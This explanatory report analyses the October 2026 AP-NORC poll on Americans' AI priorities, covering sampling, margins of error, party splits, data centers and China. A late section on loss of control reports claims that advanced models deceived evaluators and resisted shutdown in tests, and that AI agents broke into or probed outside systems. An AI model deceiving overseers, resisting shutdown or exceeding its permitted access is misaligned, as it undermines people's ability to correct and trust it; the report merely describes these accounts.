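# What Americans want the government to do about AI: the AP-NORC poll of October 2026

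## Who ran the poll, and whom did it ask?

The AP-NORC poll of October 2026 is a national survey of what Americans want their government to do about artificial intelligence (AI). About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting US workers. On AI, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Labow (2026) announced these results for the AP-NORC Center on 8 October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

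The AP-NORC Center is a polling partnership between the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The center's tenth-anniversary history dates the idea to 2010, when news organizations short of money were cutting their own polling. NORC would be responsible for the quality of the research, and AP would bring it to readers. Foundations have since paid for many of the center's projects, but the topline for this poll, which gives each question's wording and overall results, lists AP and NORC as the only funders (AP-NORC 2026).

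NORC did the interviews from Thursday 24 to Monday 28 September 2026, so events in October could not have affected the answers. Ten days later, the center published the results and AP ran its own story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Some of the worry in the answers may reflect the events of September, when the interviews began. The midterm elections, on 3 November, were five weeks away, and Beaumont and Sanders (2026), in *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party*, described an electorate deeply dissatisfied with President Donald Trump and the Republican Party. Leaders of several AI companies had called for slower development, and Trump rejected the idea two days later, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge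 in the tech industry* (2026), concern about AI evading human control was growing by the day in mid-September. The interviews began about a week later.

### How NORC makes an AmeriSpeak poll

The respondents came from AmeriSpeak, NORC's standing panel of US households. AmeriSpeak is a probability-based panel, which means that only households NORC picks at random and invites can join. Opt-in panels, by contrast, are made up of people who volunteer, usually online. The University of Massachusetts Lowell used one run by YouGov to poll likely voters in early October. *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) explains that YouGov made up for the lack of a random draw by interviewing 1,045 people and keeping 1,000 who matched a statistical profile of the electorate on gender, age, race and education.

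Matching can work well only if the pollster has picked the traits that matter. A random draw also balances the traits nobody thought of, but it balances them among the people NORC invites, and most of those people decline.

NORC therefore puts a lot of effort into recruiting households that do not join at first. According to NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), recruitment starts mainly from a master list of almost 3 million households, which covers about 97% of the household population. NORC draws addresses from it at random and sends each one a postcard, then a package with a letter and a brochure, then two more postcards. It also telephones where it can find a number. Only about 6% of households join at this stage. NORC then takes roughly one in five of the households that did not respond, sends them a courier package with a larger payment, and sends an interviewer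 to the door. About 28% of those join. Since the visited households represent all those that did not respond, the overall recruitment rate is roughly 6% plus 28% of the remaining 94%, or 32%. That is close to the 32.9% NORC reports for years with this follow-up. Including years without it, such as 2019, lowers the overall figure to about a quarter.

The doorstep visits matter especially for a poll about AI. NORC found that the people it recruited this way were more conservative, less interested in the news and less knowledgeable about science than those who joined when first asked. A panel without them would probably lean toward people who already follow AI.

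For each poll, NORC draws a new random sample of panel members. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for the poll of 23–27 July describes the usual procedure. NORC invited members by email or telephone, in English or Spanish, and offered a small payment. Of the 1,165 people in the July sample, 1,112 answered on the web and 53 by telephone. The telephone option helps include people who have no internet access or dislike using the internet. The September poll also took answers both on the web and by telephone.

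NORC then removed 83 of the July interviews, about one in fifteen, after quality checks. It drops people who skipped at least half the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time, or gave the same answer all the way down every grid of items. Under the last rule, someone who ticks "very important" all the way down one list but pays attention elsewhere stays in, which is a small part of the wider problem with rating questions.

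The last step is weighting. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of the interviews, NORC can count each of them about twice. NORC has to correct several imbalances at once, so it adjusts the weights until the sample matches known totals. In July those totals covered age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote. The vote figures came from the election results and the rest from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households.

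### Does a low response rate spoil the poll?

In July, 24.9% of the households that NORC had tried to recruit over the years had joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members it invited completed the survey. Multiplying the two gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. The rate was 6.6% in May (AP-NORC, *Survey Methodology*, 2026) and 8.7% in June (AP-NORC, 2026), so September's was probably similar. These rates are low even for AmeriSpeak, whose surveys typically reach 12% to 18%. One likely reason is that AP-NORC's monthly polls usually run for only four or five days, and NORC lists time in the field among the factors that affect the completion rate.

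Even 7.4% somewhat overstates the response rate, because it leaves out recruited households that are no longer active. Until 2025, NORC accounted for them by also multiplying by the share of recruited households that were still active. It stopped in order to match the rest of the industry, though it argues that the industry's method is wrong. In a separate note, NORC describes a company that has lost 7,000 panelists, invites the 3,000 who remain, and reports its response rate as if the 7,000 had never existed.

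None of this settles whether the results are wrong. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that the bias from nonresponse depends on two things together: how many people fail to answer, and how far they differ from the people who do. For a simple percentage, before any weighting:

bias = share who did not respond × (respondents' figure − nonrespondents' figure)

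Suppose 80% of respondents rate human control of AI as "extremely" or "very" important, and 78% of nonrespondents would do the same. At July's response rate of about 7%, the poll would overstate the true figure by 0.926 × 2, or about 1.9 points. If only 60% of nonrespondents would agree, the error would be 18.5 points, and the true figure would be between 61% and 62%, still a majority. With so few people responding, the error is nearly as large as the difference between respondents and nonrespondents, so it is small only if the two groups think alike.

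The response rate cannot show which of these is the case. In a study of telephone surveys, Pew Research Center (2017) found it an unreliable indicator of bias. AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' professional association, advises readers to look at other signs of quality, including agreement with other research.

Trump's approval rating allows one such check. In the September poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling the presidency. Pew interviewed 5,062 adults from its own panel between 28 September and 4 October and got 30%, as Kiley, Shepard and colleagues reported in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026). The close match suggests that the sample was politically balanced, but it is weaker evidence that the sample represented Americans' views on AI. If NORC weighted to the 2024 vote in September, as it had in July, its approval figure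 would tend to be about right even if the respondents were unusual in other ways.

Weighting can correct the results if too few young men without a degree answered, but it can't show whether those who answered think like those who didn't. For example, if people who worry about technology are slightly more willing to take surveys than otherwise similar people, comparing the sample with census figures won't reveal it. This risk is smaller because the questionnaire opened with questions about the direction of the country and Trump's performance, so few people can have taken part, or declined to, because of AI.

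### How precise are the numbers?

The poll surveyed 2,140 adults, nearly twice as many as most AP-NORC monthly polls. AP-NORC sorts respondents by party, and each party's group includes independents who say they lean toward it. The remaining group is small and consists of independents who lean toward neither party, people who named something else, and people who gave no answer.

Half of the interviews were with Democrats or people who lean Democratic. That is a raw count, and weighting changes how much each group contributes to the national figures. Any imbalance left after weighting would have a limited effect. For example, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. If the Democratic share of the weighted sample were ten percentage points too high and the Republican share ten points too low, the national figure of 64% would be about 2 points too high. On questions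 where the parties agree, the national figure would barely change.

The margin of sampling error for all adults is 2.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. If NORC repeated the poll many times in the same way, about 95 of every 100 results would fall within 2.9 points of the result of asking every adult the same questions. The margin covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not bias from refusals or the effects of question wording.

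A simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, would do better with 2,140 people. Its margin at a result of 50% would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,140) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

The published margin is about 1.37 times as wide. Variance grows with the square of the margin, so the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance over that of a simple random sample, is about 1.37², or 1.9. Dividing 2,140 by that factor (1.88 before rounding) leaves about 1,140. The poll is as precise as 1,140 purely random interviews would be. The same calculation works for each party group:

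| Group | Interviews | Published margin (points) | Margin if simple random (points) | Design effect | Equivalent random interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,140 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1,140 |
| Democrats, with leaners | 1,066 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 520 |
| Republicans, with leaners | 669 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 435 |
| Independents, others, no answer | 405 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 220 |

The 1,066 Democrats turn out to be only slightly more informative than the 669 Republicans.

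The doorstep recruits probably account for a good part of the lost precision. Their weights start out about five times as large as other members' weights, and unequal weights make a sample less precise. In an imaginary sample of 100 where 80 people count once and 20 count five times, the 20 supply more than half of every result, and the sample is only as precise as 56 equally weighted interviews, a design effect of 1.8. NORC accepts some loss of precision to hear from reluctant people, but it trims the weights and typically aims to keep the design effect below 2.

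Sample design widens the margin of error more in some polls than in others. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 adults from a different probability-based panel in October and published a margin of 2 points, including design effects, compared with the 1.9 that simple random sampling would have given. AP-NORC's June poll had 3,040 interviews, 900 more than September's, but its margin, 2.8 points, was only slightly smaller. NORC had interviewed extra Jewish respondents in June for a separate analysis and had to give each of them less weight in the national figures.

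Published margins of error apply to results near 50%, where sampling error is largest. For results near 80%, like the poll's top two, the margin falls to about 2.3 points.

The margin of error for a gap between two groups is larger than for either group alone, because both figures can be off in opposite directions. Independent errors combine as squares, so the margin for a gap between Democrats and Republicans is √(4.3² + 4.7²), or about 6.4 points. Adding 4.3 and 4.7 would overstate the margin, since the two errors rarely reach their limits in opposite directions at once. The margin between Republicans and the independent group is about 8 points. When both parties' figures are near 80%, the margin between them falls to about 5 points. A difference of 3 or 4 points between the parties could therefore easily be chance, but their 22-point difference on the speed of AI development is unlikely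 to be.

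## What did people want the government to prioritize, and where did the parties differ?

AP-NORC asked people how important six goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. Keeping AI under human control and protecting US workers ranked highest, with about 8 in 10 adults rating each "extremely" or "very" important. Most adults also rated minimizing environmental harm and growing the US economy this highly. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with other countries, such as China.

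These rounded figures come from Ortutay and Sanders's AP story. The table lists them beside the party differences, which come from that story and from Labow.

| Goal for the US government | Adults who rate it highly important (rounded) | Party difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar shares of both parties |
| Protecting US workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar shares of both parties |
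| Minimizing environmental harm | More than half | Democrats higher |
| Growing the US economy | More than half | Republicans higher |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half | Similar shares of both parties |
| Competing with other countries, such as China | Slightly fewer than for innovation | Republicans higher |

Where the parties' answers are called "similar," they may still differ by 3 or 4 points, because a poll of this size can't reliably detect a gap that small. A gap of 15 or 20 points would have shown up clearly.

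The two accounts differ a little on economic growth. Labow writes that the parties differ more on the environment and competition with other countries, and doesn't say whether either party rates growth more highly. Ortutay and Sanders list growth among the goals that Republicans rate more highly. Most likely, the parties do differ on growth, but less than on the other two goals.

It is a little surprising that the parties differ on growth and competition but not on innovation, since a government might give any of the three as a reason to help AI companies. One possible explanation, which the poll can't test, is that Trump has made the economy and China central to the case for moving quickly, while innovation isn't clearly associated with either party.

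People who did not rate a goal highly were not necessarily against it. In an earlier survey about energy, AP-NORC (2025) had people rate the importance of various issues on a five-point scale from "extremely important" to "not important at all", with "somewhat important" in the middle. If the September poll used the same scale, many people who gave competition with China a lower rating may still have called it somewhat important.

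Respondents also didn't have to choose between the goals. If 80% of adults rated human control highly and 80% rated protecting workers highly, at least 60% must have done both, because only 20% are missing from each group. The shares for all six goals add up to more than 300%, so the average respondent called more than three of them highly important. The order of the list therefore reflects how many people care about each goal, not what they would give up to get it.

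### Is AI developing too fast?

AP-NORC also asked about the speed of AI development in the US, which 64% of adults called "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

Majorities of both parties said "too fast," but the share was larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). The margin of error on this 22-point gap is about 6 points, so the true gap is probably between 16 and 28 points.

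It is less certain that most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. With a margin of error of 4.7 points, a result of 54% is compatible with a true share of about 49% to 59%. Ortutay and Sanders cautiously write that "only about half" of Republicans share the worry.

Close to 8 in 10 Republicans give a high priority to keeping AI under human control, but only 54% say AI is developing too fast. So at least a quarter of Republicans want the government to prioritize control but don't think development is too fast. Among Democrats, that group could be as small as 4%. A Republican who wants AI kept under control may well not want it slowed down, perhaps because they think the government can manage the risk at the current speed.

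Some of the party gap may reflect who is president. Earlier that month, Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, and Republicans may have followed his lead. The order of the questions may have encouraged this, because AP-NORC asked about Trump's performance and the direction of the country (73% said it was the wrong one) before asking about AI.

But the September argument can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats were already more likely than Republicans in January to say AI was moving too fast. Fox News (2026) reported that month that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI in the US was moving too fast, 3 in 10 thought the pace was right, and 6% thought it was too slow. The overall figures are close to AP-NORC's, and the difference between 60% and 64% saying "too fast" could be chance, since each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points.

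In the September poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older, but in the Fox News poll, voters 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast.

Several things could account for the reversal:

- **The wording.** Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, while AP-NORC asked about its *development*. A student who uses a chatbot every day might be comfortable with the first and uneasy about where the second is heading. Among voters under 30, Fox News found that 45% said AI had helped them personally and 28% said it had harmed them. Among all voters the figures were 26% and 20%, and about half said that AI had made little difference to their lives. Young people have more experience of AI on both sides, so a small change in the question could move their answers more.
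- **The sample.** Fox News interviewed 1,005 registered voters, about three-quarters of them by telephone with a live interviewer. AP-NORC interviewed adults whether or not they were registered. Young people who register to vote may differ from those who don't, and a poll of that size contains few people under 30, so its age differences are imprecise.
- **The date.** Eight months passed between the two polls, and young people may have changed their minds.

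The date seems the most likely of these explanations, though the wording probably matters too. Young adults were also the most worried age group in two other surveys from the summer of 2026, one on AI's environmental effects and one on local data centers. In the environmental survey, they had been no more worried than anyone else a year earlier. Fox News would have to repeat its January question to settle the matter.

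### Why does the environment divide the parties?

The survey on environmental effects also helps explain the party split over that goal. The AP-NORC Center carried it out in July 2026 with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), interviewing 3,424 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The center published it in mid-September, about a week before the interviews on government priorities began.

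This poll used a different kind of sample from the September poll. NORC combined members of AmeriSpeak with people from opt-in panels, then used a method it calls TrueNorth to correct for the bias that volunteers can introduce. The accuracy of the published margin of error depends on that correction. This dependence matters more for the exact level of a result than for its direction over time.

In *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, Labow (2026) reported that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% in 2025. The share who thought AI would do more to hurt the environment than to help it rose from 33% to 47%. AP-NORC's 2025 poll of 3,154 adults had a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the margin on a change between the two years is about 3.3 points, and both increases are several times larger.

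Concern rose even more among young adults. In 2025, 38% of those aged 18 to 29 were highly concerned, about the same as other age groups. In 2026, 60% were, the highest share of any group. Even if the margin of error for such a small group were 8 points in each year, the margin on the change would be about 11 points, half of the 22-point rise.

Americans also worry more about the environmental impact of AI than about that of some industries with a longer record of damage. Only about 3 in 10 adults were highly concerned about the impact of meat production or air travel (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*).

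Most of the increase came from Democrats. In 2025 the parties were fairly close. Geman, writing for the news site Axios, reported concern among 49% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. (Geman includes people who were "somewhat" concerned, but this looks like a slip. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that 72% of all adults were at least somewhat concerned, so the party figures fit only the higher levels of concern.) By July 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, compared with about half of independents and about 4 in 10 Republicans.

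The gap between the parties grew from 13 points to roughly 25 in under a year. Concern rose 18 points among Democrats. If they make up about 45% of adults, that would account for about 8 points of the 12-point rise in national concern. Concern among Republicans changed by only about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

This disagreement is probably more about the environment than about AI. Labow reported that 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans believed that climate change was happening, and that 68% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans believed humans were mostly responsible for it. Someone who doubts that emissions do much harm has little reason to want the government to minimize AI's emissions. In 2025, EPIC found that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the survey, but the gap was smallest for AI. By 2026, the party split on AI looked much more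 like the usual split on environmental issues.

### Where do the parties agree about data centers?

The parties differed less, at least in practical terms, on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Most Democrats and most Republicans supported all three rules in the table below.

| AP-NORC/EPIC poll, July 2026 | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
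|---|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about AI's environmental impact | 53% | About two-thirds | About 4 in 10 |
| Require data centers to use clean energy | About two-thirds | About 8 in 10 | 56% |
| Limit the number of new data centers | About 6 in 10 | Most | Most |
| Make data centers pay for upgrades to the electric grid | Most | Most | Most |

Support for the clean-energy rule differs by about 24 points between the parties, nearly as much as concern about AI's environmental impact does, but majorities of both parties support the rule. Since 56% of Republicans support it and only about 4 in 10 are highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, at least roughly one Republican in six must support the rule without being highly concerned.

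Those people may well be worried about electricity bills. A majority of adults told AP-NORC and EPIC that they were extremely or very concerned about the effect of data centers on local electricity prices or water supplies. Requiring companies to fund grid upgrades is as much about who pays as about the environment, so a Republican who doubts climate change can support it without contradiction.

Geography may also be a factor. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, but companies plan to build most of the new ones in rural areas, which tend to vote Republican. An engineer at Cornell University told them that the centers' water use was "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive", because a single large data center campus can strain a small town's supply.

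Republicans see more benefits in data centers than Democrats do, but enthusiasm is limited in both parties. Only about a quarter of adults thought data centers were extremely or very beneficial for technological advancement, and about 2 in 10 said the same about job creation. Even among Republicans, about 3 in 10 saw little or no benefit for jobs and infrastructure.

Other organizations' surveys are consistent with these results, which is worth checking because the AP-NORC/EPIC sample included volunteers. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported on a Pew survey of 10,548 adults from July and August. Between January and August, the share who called data centers "mostly bad" rose from 39% to 54% for the environment, from 38% to 50% for home energy costs, and from 30% to 49% for the quality of life of people nearby. Just 4% thought data centers were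 mostly good in any one of these areas. Far fewer people called them mostly bad for local jobs (24%) or local tax revenue (21%), although both figures had risen by 9 points.

Most Americans also oppose having a data center nearby. In May, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 7 in 10 Americans opposed the construction of an AI data center in their area, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 61% of adult citizens opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Majorities of both parties were opposed, including 69% of Democrats, and opposition was highest among younger adults.

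Gallup's figure is higher than Annenberg's even though its survey came first. Gallup described the building as an *AI* data center, which would explain some of the difference if people dislike AI more than they dislike data centers. The two organizations also drew their samples separately, so the comparison is loose.

These opinions might not be very firm. Kennedy notes that many Americans are unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, and views that shift by 10 or 20 points in seven months could shift again. It is also easy to support a rule when the pollster doesn't mention its drawbacks. Still, most Republicans told AP-NORC and EPIC that they wanted to limit data centers even though Trump has vocally supported them, so they were evidently not just repeating his position.

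### What do people mean by competing with China?

Competing with other countries ranked last of the six goals, with slightly fewer than half of adults rating it highly. But Trump has cited this competition to argue against slowing AI down, saying that China will gain the advantage if US companies pause. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate the goal highly, which is consistent with his position.

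The phrase could mean several things, however, and AP-NORC's rating doesn't distinguish between them. One person may want US companies to build more powerful AI as fast as possible. Another may want the government to pay for research or stop China from buying advanced chips, and may see no conflict between these and strict safety rules at home.

Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old Republican from Virginia, told AP that data centers help the US stay competitive with other countries, but he also worried about how much electricity they use. Stephanie Stewart, a schoolteacher from Utah who described herself as fairly moderate, rejected the idea of a race and did not see why China's actions should stop the US from being "more human about it".

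Other polls have asked more directly how people weigh competition with China against caution. The answers depend heavily on the wording.

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the US, while 2 in 10 preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution. Taken alone, this poll would suggest that competition with China was a minor concern, even for Republicans.

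But Fox News did not mention that caution might cause the US to fall behind, so respondents could choose the careful approach and assume that the US would stay ahead. The news site Politico included this risk in its question in September 2026, and the result was much closer. According to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many people, especially Trump voters, also wanted the US to keep its lead over China and other countries.

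The two polls probably differ because many people favor caution until someone mentions losing to China. The nine months between the polls are unlikely to explain the difference. Public worry about AI seems to have grown over that period, which should have made people more willing to slow down, but they were less willing in the later poll.

A third poll fits less well with the view that Republicans give priority to competing with China. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow a country like China to take the lead. Overall, 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation, and 23% were not sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say limited regulation (48% to 42%).

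That 6-point difference is probably noise, because the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points if each party accounted for about 400 of the 1,000 interviews. Republicans were not clearly less worried about light regulation than Democrats were, even though the question presented losing ground to China as the drawback of strict rules.

These results are compatible. Politico asked about slowing down and falling behind, whereas Napolitan News Service asked about regulation, and a Republican can want the US to stay ahead while also wanting the government to set rules for AI companies. The AP-NORC poll shows the same pattern, where Republicans rated human control about as highly as Democrats did but were much less likely to say that AI was developing too fast. Many Republican voters seem willing to accept rules as long as those rules don't make the US lose its lead.

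Views about who is ahead today may also affect the answers. Seth (2026), in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, described a Pew survey in which more than a third of Americans named China as the global leader in AI. A warning about losing the lead may not mean much to people who think the US has already lost it. They might conclude that the US has to hurry to catch up, or that there is less to lose by being careful.

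## What does it mean to want AI kept under human control?

"Keeping AI under human control" is at least as vague as "competing with other countries". The 8 in 10 adults who rated it highly could have pictured a computer that won't shut down when told to, a bank's software rejecting a loan application, or a few executives deciding everyone's future.

They may not have feared any of these. Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk that powerful models could evade human control "has been emerging as a more pressing concern", but they are describing the news, not a result of the poll. Neither their story nor Labow's summary gives a percentage for people who fear losing control of AI.

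People can want AI kept under human control without expecting to lose that control, just as most drivers want brakes but don't expect to crash. Someone might rate human control as extremely important because they think a disaster is likely, or because they think one is unlikely but would be terrible. They might also do so just because the goal is hard to argue with, since few people would tell a pollster that AI should be outside human control.

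The people AP interviewed had a mix of concerns. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up the killer robots of *Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he felt he could do nothing to control where AI was going. Stewart, the Utah schoolteacher who rejected the idea of a race with China, was frustrated that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want".

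Roughly, someone who wants human control could want any of three things:

- A person makes the final decision in each case, such as whether to hire an applicant.
- People can correct or stop an AI system that is doing something they don't want.
- Elected governments, rather than AI companies, set the rules.

Any one of these can exist without the others. A doctor could approve every recommendation from a system that its developers don't know how to correct. A company could have perfect control of its AI and use it in ways that most voters hate. An elected government could decide to let software hire people with no human involved.

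### Who should make the final decision?

Fewer than 1 in 10 adults would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026.

Many respondents wanted more than for a human to make the final decision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI shouldn't play any part in it. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. A law requiring a person to approve every hiring recommendation an AI system made would therefore match the wishes of about a third of the public, while about half would still object to AI being used in hiring at all.

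People could also easily follow such a law while exercising little control. A recruiter who spends ten seconds on each applicant and accepts whatever the software suggests is technically making the final decision. Some people who want to keep AI out entirely may have this in mind, while others may dislike the idea of software judging people.

PureSpectrum, a market research company, supplied an opt-in online sample with quotas for traits like age and region. People who take online surveys are probably more comfortable with computers than most. Respondents who click without reading also tend to inflate unpopular answers. Both problems would make the public look more willing to let AI decide than it is, so the true share who are willing is probably still under 1 in 10.

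About three-quarters of respondents also wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Disclosure fits the same idea of control, because people can't ask a human to reconsider a decision if they don't know AI made it.

Doubts about accuracy don't fully explain the resistance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, asked people to imagine that AI had proved better than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% wanted AI alone to read the scans, while 81% wanted AI and a human to read them together and 14% wanted only a human. The 81% may still have been thinking about accuracy, since two readers can catch more mistakes than one.

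People were much more willing to involve AI in reading scans than in the decisions on the Rutgers list. Only 14% would have kept AI away from the scans, compared with about half for hiring or parole. The assumption that AI was better must explain some of this difference. But choosing which patient gets treated first is also partly a moral question, unlike finding a tumor. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 23% had a great deal or a fair amount. Somewhat more (32%) trusted it to make unbiased decisions.

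Of the three meanings, this one fits the AP-NORC result best. Fewer than 1 in 10 adults are willing to let AI make the final decision, so large majorities of both parties must oppose it. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated human control highly.

### Could people stop an AI system that went wrong?

People who work on AI safety are usually thinking of a more dramatic problem, loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, sets out their argument that the most advanced models already pursue goals their operators didn't set, and that some have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. On this view, keeping AI under human control is an unsolved technical problem.

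Most respondents probably didn't know the phrase in this technical sense. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got an average of 48% right, about the same as random guessing.

But by late September, anyone who followed the news could have learned the general idea. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), from 16 September, reports that Anthropic head Dario Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for slowing the development of advanced AI. Ortutay and Sanders write that company leaders wanted to give government regulation time to catch up.

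AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had also been involved in real incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, as the company recounts in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). On 16 September, The Express Tribune ran a story about OpenAI's "rogue agents", which had probed Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack.

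It isn't clear how many of AP-NORC's respondents had heard about any of this, or believed it. In a poll for Politico on 13–15 September, about half of adults said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

### How many people expect a catastrophe?

Pollsters have asked about the worst case, human extinction, in several ways. The table below includes the Politico poll, which the firm Public First conducted online, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September. (Quinnipiac's number of respondents, 1,202, comes from Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).) Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports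 a poll by the magazine The Argument, and YouGov (2023) provides an older result for comparison.

| Source | Date of poll | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
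| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

One person could honestly give all three answers from the 2026 polls, even though the polls seem to disagree sharply. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone might well be very concerned and call the risk moderate or worse, but would still say that extinction is unlikely.

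A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a similar point about YouGov's wording. Asking how *concerned* people are mixes up how likely they think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Since nearly everyone thinks extinction would be very bad, many people will say they are concerned even if few expect it to happen.

The number of Americans who fear an AI catastrophe depends on what counts as fear. Roughly a quarter expect one. Politico's figures are compatible with this, since 17% of its respondents said the destruction of humanity was "almost certain" and another 20% called the risk "significant". Around 7 in 10 are at least somewhat worried, and only this broader share comes close to the 8 in 10 who rate human control highly.

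Even people who expect a catastrophe may not feel strongly about it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but nearly all of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI as one of their top two issues. Some may have given a dramatic answer without much thought, or they may think politicians can't do anything about it.

### Do the people who want control think the risks are serious?

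The best evidence that they often don't comes from a poll taken on 18–21 September, a few days before AP-NORC's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

That is a difference of 24 points between the parties, although they rated human control about equally. If around 80% of Republicans give control a high priority and only 29% think the risks are very serious, then at least 51% of Republicans, or nearly two-thirds of those who rate control highly, want control without thinking the risks are very serious. Among Democrats, the same calculation gives at least 27%, or about a third of those who rate control highly.

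These numbers are rough because they combine two polls with different samples, and YouGov asked about the risks of AI in general, which could include job losses or fake videos. Republicans who didn't choose "very serious" may have picked a milder answer rather than dismissed the risks. But the difference is too big for these problems to fully explain. Many Republicans, and quite a few Democrats, seem to want human control as a precaution or on principle.

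Many people also worry less about AI escaping control than about what humans will do with it. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Those who chose human misuse may still think AI agents are unsafe. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

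Taken literally, human control does not prevent misuse, because a system that always obeys its user is fully under human control even if the user is planning an attack. People who want human control because they fear misuse must therefore also want someone to control the users, which is closer to wanting rules than to wanting an off switch.

An earlier survey linked control and development more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) covers 2,000 adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. A majority said either that no one should ever develop "expert-level" AI or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. The institute classed just under 1 in 10 as "bought in" to the technology.

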